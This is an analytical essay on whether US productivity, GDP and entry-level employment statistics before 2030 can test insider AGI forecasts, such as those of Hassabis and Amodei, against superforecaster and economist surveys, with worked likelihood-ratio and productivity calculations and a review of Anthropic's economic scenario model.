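# Productivity and entry-level employment statistics as tests of insider AGI timelines

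## The forecasts in dispute and the statistics used to test them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most cognitive work as well as skilled people. Many people who work at or close to the leading AI laboratories expect it within a few years. Forecasters with good records across many subjects mostly expect it later, often by around two decades. AGI should change how much an economy produces and whom it employs, and some laboratory leaders have made numerical forecasts, including the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Statistical agencies already measure output, hours and jobs, so their figures seem to be a way to check the forecasts before anyone can say whether AGI has arrived.

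### Two groups and their dates

"Insider timelines" are forecasts, by people at or near the laboratories, that AGI is a few years off. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, gave one of the clearest in October 2026, when he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years, between late 2028 and late 2029. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, summarizes his definition as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) gives a stricter definition, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In June he had said three to five years, so the latest date in his range moved earlier by well over a year in four months.

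OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, places AGI more or less in the present. When the company launched its GPT-6 Astra model on September 3, 2026, he told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, is firmer than his words. His claim is too loose for any statistic to refute, and if AGI in his sense is already here, it is compatible with an economy that looks much as it did before.

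The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for a scenario called AI 2027, publishes far more precise forecasts. One of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. By AGI the group means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues 2026) gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that such AI, able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put even odds on reaching a lesser milestone before 2029, which was AI good enough that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. By November every author expected that milestone in 2027, mainly because METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical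 rate. The forecast is not very settled, since one report could shift it by a year, and the group said it had published in a hurry. The group also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development down, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) had made explicit in August.

The other side of the dispute consists of generalist forecasters, especially "superforecasters". The Forecasting Research Institute uses that term for people who finished in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament, or who did very well on the public platform Good Judgment Open. The institute surveys them every month alongside AI experts and members of the public, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers answers from April and May 2026, reports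 that the median superforecaster expects AGI in 2047 and the median AI expert in 2050.

Those years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which both groups considered 80 percent likely. Multiplied by that 80 percent, the superforecasters' chance of AGI by 2047 is about 40 percent. The institute also reports that the experts gave a 25 percent chance by 2039, or about 20 percent after the same adjustment. The experts' chance of AGI before 2030 is presumably in single digits.

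Some of the gap between the groups' forecasts comes from their definitions. The institute asked about a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. More than half the panel must also agree that the system exists. A system running only inside a laboratory could meet the AI Futures Project's definition and fail the institute's for months, perhaps years. But the project sets its skill threshold at top experts, above the institute's 90th percentile, so definitions can't explain a gap of twenty years.

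Skill at forecasting does not by itself lead to a late date, either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 entrants to a contest on AI progress, some with strong forecasting records. Half expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. The organizers had recruited them mainly through posts on X and a monthly newsletter from AI Digest, so they were probably already interested in AI. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cautions that forecasters with good general records earned them on near-term current events, and that their skill may not carry over to distant and radically new ones. Company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems, but they also sell those systems.

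Recent experience favors the insiders, at least on what AI can do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By his rule of thumb, what the leaders said would take six months took six to 18. Applying the same ratio to Hassabis's two to three years gives a range of 2028 to 2035, though a rule drawn from six-month forecasts may not hold over several years. The superforecasters' predictions also date from the spring, before much of this year's news, and may have changed since.

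### From what AI can do to what it changes

Todd's scorecard also shows that by September 2026 AI had reached 94 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, when he had forecast 32 percent for the end of the year. GDP and employment showed no large effects by then, as he and most other forecasters had expected. A benchmark measures what a system can do on a fixed set of problems, while GDP and employment statistics measure what changes once firms use it.

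Diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, lies between the two. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and that the true figure was 5.7 percent. Diffusion was faster than forecast, but more than nine-tenths of tasks were still done without AI. Economic statistics reflect only the AI capabilities already in use, so they are a late and partial measure of capability. They still have advantages over benchmarks. A benchmark at 94 percent has little room left to distinguish a good system from a better one, and laboratories can train models to score well on a benchmark but not on GDP.

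The broadest of these statistics is labor productivity: real output per hour worked, where "real" means after removing inflation. It rises when people find better ways of working, and also when they simply get more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate the first of those. Statisticians take the growth of output and subtract the growth of hours and of capital, each weighted by its share of costs:

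TFP growth = output growth − (labor share × growth of hours) − (capital share × growth of capital)

Suppose output grows 3 percent, hours worked 1 percent and capital 4 percent, and labor accounts for 60 percent of costs and capital for 40 percent. Labor productivity rises by about 2 percent, but total factor productivity (TFP) rises by only 3 − (0.6 × 1) − (0.4 × 4) = 0.8 percent. This difference matters when companies are spending heavily on data centers, because the extra capital can raise output per hour even without any gain in efficiency.

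For jobs, researchers rely on AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. Programmers and customer service agents score high and roofers low. The score doesn't show whether AI replaces workers or helps them, and two researchers can rank the same occupation differently if one measures what AI could do and the other measures actual use.

"Entry-level white-collar work" has no official definition, but it commonly means first jobs in offices and professions, such as junior analyst, paralegal or trainee programmer. Statistical agencies rarely record seniority, so researchers usually use age instead and count workers in their early twenties in occupations highly exposed to AI. This count includes 24-year-olds with three years' experience and misses 40-year-olds who are changing careers.

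### Who publishes the figures, and how late

Two federal agencies produce most of the American series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics covers jobs and productivity, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis covers GDP and investment. They normally publish on the following timetable.

| Series | Publisher | Frequency | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll jobs by industry; employment and unemployment by age and occupation | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Monthly | About a week after the month ends |
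| GDP and business investment | Bureau of Economic Analysis | Quarterly | About four weeks, with revisions in each of the next two months |
| Labor productivity | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Quarterly | About five weeks, with a revision a month or so later |
| TFP | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Annual | About three months after the year ends |
| Near-complete job counts from unemployment insurance records | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Quarterly | Five to six months |
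| Employment and pay by occupation | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Annual | Close to a year |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the newest labor productivity figure, which covers the year to the third quarter of 2026. Like all first readings, it is provisional, and the agencies revise these figures for years as fuller records come in.

Official surveys provide little data on young workers in specific occupations. The monthly payroll survey of employers collects neither age nor occupation. The household survey, of about 60,000 homes, collects both, but a group as narrow as programmers aged 22 to 25 has only a few dozen respondents. Much of the research on junior hiring therefore uses records from private payroll companies.

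The delays also limit what the statistics can show before 2030. By the end of 2029, the Bureau of Labor Statistics should have published twelve more quarters of labor productivity data, the last for July to September 2029. TFP for 2029 will follow in spring 2030. If AGI arrives at the early end of Hassabis's range, at most four of those twelve quarters will come after it, and if it arrives at the late end, none will. Even if it arrives before 2028, as the AI Futures Project forecasts, only about seven will. Figures from before 2030 will mostly reflect the systems that lead up to AGI, with little or no data on AGI itself.

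### When an observation counts as evidence

An economic figure tests rival forecasts only to the extent that they gave it different probabilities. Suppose, as an invented example, that insider timelines imply a 30 percent chance that labor productivity grows by more than 3 percent in some year before 2030, and generalist forecasts imply a 10 percent chance. The likelihood ratio for such a year is then 30 to 10, or three to one. If one occurs, someone who began undecided, at odds of one to one, should move to odds of three to one, or 75 percent confidence in the insiders.

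Now suppose no fast year comes. That outcome had a probability of 70 percent under the insider view and 90 percent under the generalist view, a ratio of about 0.78. The undecided person's confidence in the insider view therefore falls from 50 percent to 44. Although a boom would have been good evidence for the insider view, its absence is only weak evidence against it, because a boom had just a 30 percent chance even under that view.

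If the insider view had given the fast year a 90 percent chance and the other view had given it 10 percent, its absence would have a likelihood ratio of 10 to 90, and confidence in the insider view would fall from 50 percent to 10. If both views had given it 10 percent, neither outcome would change anyone's confidence. Anyone who argues from ordinary productivity that AGI is far off must therefore also show that near AGI would have made productivity extraordinary by now. A fall in junior hiring is likewise not enough to show that AGI is close, because less capable AI, or something else entirely, might also reduce junior hiring.

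Generalist forecasters also expect AI to advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, based on a survey that closed in February 2026, superforecasters put the probability of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 at 55 percent. Even in the moderate scenario, AI completes coding tasks that would take a person five days and manages complex business roles. People who expect that much progress can also expect some effect on jobs and output, and the larger the effect they expect, the closer the likelihood ratio comes to one.

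The first question is whether insider timelines predict changes before 2030 that are large enough to show up in these series and larger than generalist forecasters would expect anyway. The second is how far the absence of such changes should lower confidence in the timelines. That depends heavily on the answer to the first question, but also on how easily slow adoption, noisy data or the productivity J-curve could hide a real effect. In the J-curve, firms' spending on new ways of working goes uncounted, which makes early gains look smaller than they are.

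## What insiders and other forecasters predict for growth and jobs

Economic data could count against some insider statements much more easily than others. Demis Hassabis forecasts AGI between late 2028 and late 2029 but attaches no growth rate or number of lost jobs, so anyone testing his forecast with official statistics has to assume what AGI would do to the economy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a dated economic prediction in 2025 that put a number and a time limit on the loss of entry-level jobs. Company leaders also issue conditional warnings about what powerful AI might do to workers, without giving a date or probability. Of these three kinds of statement, only a dated economic prediction can be proved wrong by economic data on a known day. Amodei has made all three, sometimes within one essay, and they are easy to confuse.

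### Amodei's predictions since 2025

In late May 2025 Amodei told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. That wording is mostly the journalists' paraphrase. In his own words, he described a future in which cancer is cured, "the economy grows at 10% a year", and 20 percent of people have no job. "Could" gives no probability, but he later called the claim a prediction, so it seems fair to read it as something he thought likely.

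The forecast window, counted from the interview, opened in May 2026 and closes at the end of May 2030, so statistics up to the end of 2029 will miss its last five months. News outlets keep repeating the forecast without its starting date. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gave the range as one to five years in early November, and *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) did much the same three weeks later. A reader who counts from those articles gets a deadline in November 2031, and if the starting date moves each time the forecast is repeated, the forecast can never be shown to be wrong.

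The baseline for "half" is less clear. On the strictest reading, half as many people will hold entry-level white-collar jobs in spring 2030 as in 2025. Economists would more naturally compare the 2030 number with what it would have been without AI, because a recession could also reduce it. Amodei could also mean half of job openings, but this distinction matters less than it seems to, because people don't stay in entry-level jobs for long. If they move up after three years and firms halve their hiring of beginners, then three years later half as many people will hold these jobs without any layoffs, so layoff counts might not show any of the decline.

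Amodei could easily be right about entry-level jobs and wrong about unemployment, which is a separate and much bolder prediction. Suppose one worker in ten has an entry-level white-collar job. This share is invented, since no agency counts these jobs. If half of them disappear, and everyone who loses one keeps looking and finds nothing, unemployment rises from about 4 percent to 9, still below Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent. In a labor force of roughly 167 million, reaching that range would put some 10 to 26 million more people out of work than now, and many of them would have to be experienced workers.

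Amodei repeated the jobs forecast in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted it as saying that AI "will disrupt" half of these jobs within one to five years. The earlier forecast had used "could" and "wipe out", so the new wording is more certain but predicts less, since "disrupt" also covers a job that survives with different duties. Elsewhere in the essay he wrote "displace", so he probably hadn't changed his mind about the outcome. He also agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet.

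In the same sentence he gave a much shorter range, one to two years, for AI more capable than everyone. He gave the jobs forecast up to five years because he thought many companies would take years to put AI to use. So he already allows for slow adoption, but only for a few years of it. He expected start-ups to either help old firms adopt AI or replace them.

The essay also explains why he would "bet pretty strongly" against the usual pattern, in which workers displaced by machines find other work. He argues that AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did and covers a wider range of mental work. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one field could once have tried another, but AI may take over all of these jobs at once. Earlier machines also left gaps for people to fill, but AI companies find each model's weaknesses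 and train the next model to remove them.

By May he sounded more hopeful. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported that at an event in New York he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI automates 90 percent of a job, Amodei said, people do the remaining 10 percent, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. Whether this saves jobs depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. If prices fall in step with costs, then

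employment after ÷ employment before = (productivity after ÷ productivity before)^(elasticity − 1)

Elasticity here is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If productivity rises tenfold, employment stays the same with an elasticity of 1, doubles with 1.3, and halves with 0.7. A halving is also Amodei's figure for entry-level jobs. The paradox is therefore compatible with both his prediction and its opposite, depending on the elasticity, which nobody knows for most kinds of office work.

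Lichtenberg's description of the remarks as a change of narrative seems overstated. Amodei had already used the 90 percent example, about farm machinery, in January, and then argued that AI would break the pattern. In May he added that AI was moving faster than all previous technologies and might cause a "big disruption".

Amodei (2026) returned to the darker view in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that if AI keeps improving at its established rate for only another year or two, AI companies will probably have a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He also wrote of a "decent possibility" that AI will cause significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, but gave no date or size for that loss. He did not withdraw his 2025 prediction in the essay, and it still has until May 2030 to come true.

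Anthropic's companion page, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, recommends policies for unemployment of about 5 percent, of 10 percent, and at an "unprecedented" level, but gives no probabilities for them. The middle level, 10 percent, was the bottom of Amodei's range a year earlier. Anthropic published further scenarios in September. The headline that Jassem (2026) took from them in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* is milder than the 2025 forecast.

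Amodei said in December that the risk to jobs could slow the introduction of AI in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*. If that happens, his warnings will have helped prevent what he predicted, and low unemployment in 2030 will be weak evidence of how capable AI has become.

### Other insiders, and a scenario for 2026

Few other insiders have been as specific. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that his company would "probably in 2025" have AI able to work as a mid-level engineer. Axios reported that he expected this to reduce the need for human programmers eventually, but he gave no date for that. Sam Altman of OpenAI has predicted the disappearance of "whole classes of jobs", also with no date. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made a bolder prediction in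 February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. That sets a deadline of August 2027, well before Amodei's. But he was talking about tasks rather than jobs, and he didn't say whether a task counts as automated once AI is able to do it or only once employers let it.

AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes the economy of late 2026, so readers can now compare its account with events. In the scenario, AI has begun to take some jobs and has created others, and the stock market has risen 30 percent over the year. The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil because AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches, while people who know how to manage and check teams of AIs earn a great deal. By mid-2027, companies have almost stopped hiring new programmers.

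This is one detailed story, and its authors never claimed that each detail was likely. "Turmoil" is also hard to score. The scenario is still useful for working out what short timelines imply. They imagined AI overtaking human researchers in 2027, but still expected the labor market of late 2026 to look normal outside one profession. Ordinary national unemployment in 2026 would therefore fit their view, while a healthy market for junior programmers would be a surprise.

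### The view of Anthropic's chief economist

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay in July 2026 that is in tension with his employer's warnings. Drawing on 18 months of the company's research, he saw no significant impact of AI on the American labor market, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, there was about one job opening for each unemployed person, and employment among people of prime working age was close to its highest in decades. He also found that unemployment had risen no more among workers whose tasks are often automated with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than among workers in less exposed jobs.

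McCrory's explanation was that AI's abilities remain "stubbornly jagged". Every occupation in the Labor Department's database of occupational tasks includes at least one task that Claude does not handle. Somebody still has to direct the system and catch its mistakes, and people who know the subject get better results. He did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, "at least not because of AI".

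McCrory's and Amodei's forecasts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because they cover different periods. McCrory's runs to July 2027, and Amodei's ends 34 months later. If both are right, unemployment must rise from around 4 percent to at least 10 percent in under three years. That would be extraordinary without a financial crisis, though unemployment rose at a similar pace in the recession of 2008 and 2009, from 5 percent to 10 percent in about two years.

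McCrory's unemployment comparison is also a poor measure of entry-level work. A graduate who cannot find a first job as an analyst may stay at university or take a job in a shop, and the statistics would not count her as an unemployed analyst in either case. McCrory noted that hiring of young workers in exposed occupations had softened over the past year, a pattern that payroll records show in more detail. He also allowed that standard economic models permit something much more dramatic if AI begins to automate innovation. He and Amodei mainly disagree about how soon, and to what extent, AI will work without the people who now supervise it.

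### What economists expect from capable AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the economic effects of AI is the best evidence on what people outside the AI labs expect. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago led it with Otto Kuusela. It covers 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Of the AI experts, 27 worked in the AI industry and 25 in policy research. The questionnaire took about eight hours, and only about 3 percent of the invited economists and AI experts completed it, so those who did may be unusually interested in the subject.

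The researchers described three levels that AI might reach by 2030. In the slow scenario, it writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it completes five-day coding tasks, and robotaxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can work in any home or factory. An ability counts only if AI performs the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do, and respondents judge how widely it is used.

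Economists gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined probability of 61 percent. They then forecast the economy under each scenario and also without assuming any particular one.

| Economists' forecasts | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the scenario | 39% | 47% | 14% | |
| GDP growth per year, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Labor productivity growth per year, to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
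| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Unemployment at ages 20 to 24, 2030 | 9% | 10% | 11% | 9.5% |

The economists expected AI to make great advances but growth to stay close to its average of 2.4 percent over the previous five years. Even in the rapid scenario, their median unemployment forecast was well below Amodei's 10 percent. When the researchers pooled the forecasts for 2030, the standard deviation was about 2.5 percentage points, so unemployment of 10 percent is around two standard deviations above what the economists expected, which makes it unlikely but plausible.

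The economists also forecast labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. People who stop looking no longer count as unemployed, so participation can show job losses that the unemployment rate doesn't. Participation was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. The economists expected it to be 61 percent at the start of 2030, partly because the population is aging, and about 59 percent in the rapid scenario. The slow and rapid scenarios differ by a little over two points. Participation fell by about three points in the first two months of the Covid-19 pandemic but recovered, whereas the economists expected a decline due to AI to last.

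Superforecasters and AI experts also had a median growth forecast of 2.5 percent. Under rapid progress, both groups' median was 3.7 percent, slightly above the economists'. The AI experts include staff of AI companies, so their forecasts suggest that Amodei's economic views may not be typical of his industry. However, 27 people are a small sample, and the published medians combine them with the policy researchers.

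To explain why such capable AI would change so little by 2030, economists most often cited slow and uneven diffusion in their written answers, noting that electricity and the personal computer took decades to raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of power and chips, trade wars, and an aging population. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI is better than people at most tasks and no more expensive, the economists expected it to assist with only 24 percent of working hours in 2030. Amodei would dispute that assumption, and he may be right, since adoption had already exceeded most forecasts by the end of 2025.

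The survey may understate the possible effects. The researchers concede that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical charts shown beside each question. Also, AI that reached the rapid scenario only in 2030 would have had little time to affect growth in the previous five years. Timing is much less of a problem for the 2050 forecasts, which are still modest. Economists expected that after two decades with such AI, growth would be 3.5 percent a year and participation would be 55 percent. AI experts expected growth of 5.3 percent.

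### The range of published growth forecasts

The economists in the survey look more optimistic than most official and commercial forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute compared their growth forecast of 2.5 percent with nine others for the same years. Eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent, and only the White House budget office's, at 2.8 percent, was higher.

Forecasts of AI's own contribution to growth vary much more. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 of them, ranging from 0.07 to 30 extra percentage points of growth a year. Some are for total factor productivity, some for labor productivity and some for world output, but these different measures explain very little of the 400-fold difference.

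The lowest comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, and it takes only a short multiplication. He assumed that AI could affect 20 percent of tasks, that automating 23 percent of those would be profitable within ten years, and that doing so would save 27 percent of their labor costs. Labor accounts for about 57 percent of the total cost, so

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

That is a TFP gain of 0.7 percent over a decade, or 0.07 percent a year. The first three inputs reflect AI as of about 2023, and an insider would reject all of them. But if AI could affect 60 percent of tasks, firms automated half of those within five years, and each automated task saved half its labor cost, the same formula would give a gain of about 8.6 percent over five years, or 1.7 percentage points a year. The formula is an approximation for small changes and is unreliable for changes this large. Still, the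 result suggests that cheaper office work alone would not bring growth close to 10 percent a year.

Most of the other estimates fall between Acemoglu's and roughly that level. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, put AI's contribution at 0.15 points a year. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points for the countries where AI can affect the most work, including the United States. Goldman Sachs estimated 1.5 points, but for the ten years after widespread adoption, which may not start before 2030.

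The very high growth figures come from models in which AI replaces nearly all labor. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled an economy that becomes fully automated within 20 years and grows by up to about 18 percent a year. Everyone in it keeps a job, but wages fall by around 85 percent, so unemployment statistics would look normal while workers became much poorer. The highest figure, 30 percent a year by 2035, comes from Epoch AI's GATE model, though its lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not personally expect this in the United States within ten years.

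Amodei's view falls roughly in the gap between 2.8 and 18 points on Cunningham's list. His May 2025 scenario had growth of 10 percent, about eight points above normal, and in January he wrote that 10 to 20 percent a year might be possible. He has published no model for these figures. His stated reason is that AI will speed up science and its own development.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) attributes the spread of forecasts to disagreement over three questions: whether AI will master work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success, whether regulation and habit will keep firms from using it, and whether it can automate research. The last question matters most for the extreme forecasts. If AI only makes existing work cheaper, output rises to a higher level and growth then returns to normal. If AI also produces new ideas, and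 adding computers adds AI researchers, growth can keep accelerating. In May 2026, AI Frontiers judged that the evidence so far favored the skeptics, but noted that the forecasts of explosive growth were not about 2026.

### A joint claim about capability and its effects

The survey suggests that Amodei and the economists disagree more about what advanced AI would do to an economy than about how good AI will become. Someone who was certain of the rapid scenario but accepted the economists' median view of its consequences would forecast growth of 3.3 percent and unemployment of 6 percent. That growth rate is only 0.8 points above the economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent, while Amodei's forecast of 10 percent is 7.5 points above it.

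The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion by splitting up the variance in the economists' forecasts. For GDP growth to 2030, about four-fifths of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario accounted for 16 percent, and disagreement about which scenario would occur for 0.3 percent. Cunningham had argued instead, in 2025, that forecasters mostly share the same economics and differ about AI.

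His view may still hold for the dispute with insiders. The calculation covers only the economists who took part, and they disagreed little about AI progress, with half of them putting the chance of rapid progress between about 7 and 20 percent. The scenarios also combine software and robots, so two people who chose the same one may have pictured different machines. Amodei's "country of geniuses", with millions of copies working at once, may go well beyond the rapid scenario, in which case part of the 7.5 points would reflect different expectations about AI. The institute's position does get support from its monthly panel in February 2026, where people who answered similar questions considered rapid progress more likely than the survey's respondents had, yet forecast much the same economy.

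A prediction like Amodei's therefore requires AI to become capable enough, firms to adopt it quickly, and employers to use it to replace people rather than to expand what those people do. Suppose someone gives a 60 percent chance to AGI by 2028 and, if it comes, a 30 percent chance that firms will have used it to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs by May 2030. The chance of both is 18 percent. Suppose also that the jobs could not disappear on that scale without AGI. If most of the jobs are still there in May 2030, the combined prediction has failed, but this person's confidence that AGI arrived by 2028 should fall only from 60 percent to 51. Out of 100 cases, the jobs survive in 82, and AGI arrives by 2028 in 42 of those. By May 2030, there would also be more direct ways to tell whether AGI had arrived.

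Someone who shares Amodei's view of diffusion, and puts the chance of those job losses given AGI at 90 percent, would have to lower their confidence in AGI by 2028 much further after the same outcome, from 60 percent to 13 percent. How well the statistics test an insider's timeline therefore depends on how fast that insider expects firms to adopt AI. Amodei allows a few years. Even the camp that a Carnegie Endowment paper calls "the alarmed" expects AI to take roughly the next decade to replace a large part of white-collar labor, so the figures for 2030 could easily be ordinary even if that camp is right.

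Another weakness of growth figures is that the economists' forecasts for the different scenarios overlap so much. In their pooled forecasts, growth averaging more than about 4.6 percent a year through 2029 has a 10 percent chance overall and a little over 25 percent under rapid progress. Even such a boom would be less than three times as likely under rapid progress as it is overall.

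## How large the effects would be by 2030 and when the scenarios separate

A date for AGI does not imply any particular GDP figure without an economic model. The most detailed recent model comes from Anthropic, Amodei's own company. In September 2026 the Anthropic Institute published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper with three possible paths for the American economy up to the start of 2030, labelled modest, substantial and extreme change. The paper attaches no probabilities to the paths and says that none is a prediction. "These scenarios are not predetermined," Peter McCrory, one of the five authors, said in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

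Anthropic sells the technology in question, so its choice of scenarios deserves close scrutiny. But the paper's equations are public, so anyone can change the inputs and recalculate the results. Daron Acemoglu, whose growth estimate is the lowest on Cunningham's list, was among the economists who commented on a draft. Anthropic did not ask them to endorse the conclusions, according to *What will our economic future look like?*, the web page that accompanies the paper.

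### Five inputs and one formula

The model has two groups of workers. Managers, professionals, sales staff and office workers form the cognitive group, with 62.4 percent of employment, and AI affects only their work. Each job consists of tasks, such as reviewing contracts. A firm can use AI on some contracts while people review the rest as before. Five inputs describe the AI:

- *m* is the share of all the economy's tasks, weighted by wages, that AI can affect. Its ceiling is 0.624, which is all cognitive work.
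- *d* is diffusion, the share of those tasks that people or firms actually do with AI.
- *a* is the productivity gain each time they do so, in natural logarithms. A value of 0.45 means a rise of 57 percent, because e^0.45 is about 1.57.
- The automation share is the fraction of AI use that replaces a worker on the task (automation use) rather than helping one (complementary use).
- The last input is the number of new tasks for people that appear for each task AI automates.

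The scenarios share the same *m* and *d* in mid-2026 and then move apart.

| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect (*m*) | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Share of those done with AI (*d*) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Gain per task (*a*) | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of all tasks AI performs (*m* × *d*) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
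| Automation share | as in 2030 | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks per automated task | as in 2030 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The starting value of *m* comes from records of how people use Claude at work. The starting value of *d* comes from Census Bureau surveys, in which 18 percent of firms, accounting for 32 percent of employment, used AI in late 2025. Korinek and colleagues set *d* well below those figures because firms that use AI usually use it for only a few tasks.

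The resulting 1.4 percent is well below the 5.7 percent of work tasks that Todd counts as already AI-assisted at the end of 2025. The two figures measure different things, since Todd's probably gives more weight to light assistance. Even so, the modest scenario reaches only 4 percent by 2030. Anthropic acknowledges that some economists who read the draft thought this scenario understated what the data already show.

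The effect on total factor productivity (TFP) takes one multiplication. Suppose the economy spends $100 on producing its output, of which $60 pays for labor. In the substantial scenario AI can affect 30 percent of that labor, or $18 worth. Firms use it on 40 percent of the $18, or $7.20. Multiplying by the gain of 0.45 gives a saving of about $3.24 per $100 of output. In general,

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

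and for the substantial scenario

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 ≈ 0.032,

or about 3 percent. The rule behind it is Hulten's theorem, by which a small cost saving in one activity raises productivity in the whole economy by the saving times that activity's share of total spending. Acemoglu's calculation has the same form with smaller inputs. For big changes the formula overshoots somewhat. Korinek and colleagues get 2.9 percent from their exact equations here, and in the extreme scenario about 13 percent where the formula gives 14.

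The formula does not include the automation share or new tasks. A task becomes cheaper by the same amount whether AI replaces the worker or helps her, so two economies could have the same TFP and very different job markets.

### Three versions of 2030

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
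| GDP relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| TFP relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | 0 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

On the no-AI path, the economy grows at a steady 2 percent a year. In the modest scenario, GDP is only about ten months ahead of that path. In the substantial scenario, growth exceeds the 4.7 percent reached in the best year of the dot-com boom, yet unemployment rises by less than a percentage point. Only the extreme scenario reaches the growth and unemployment that Amodei has described.

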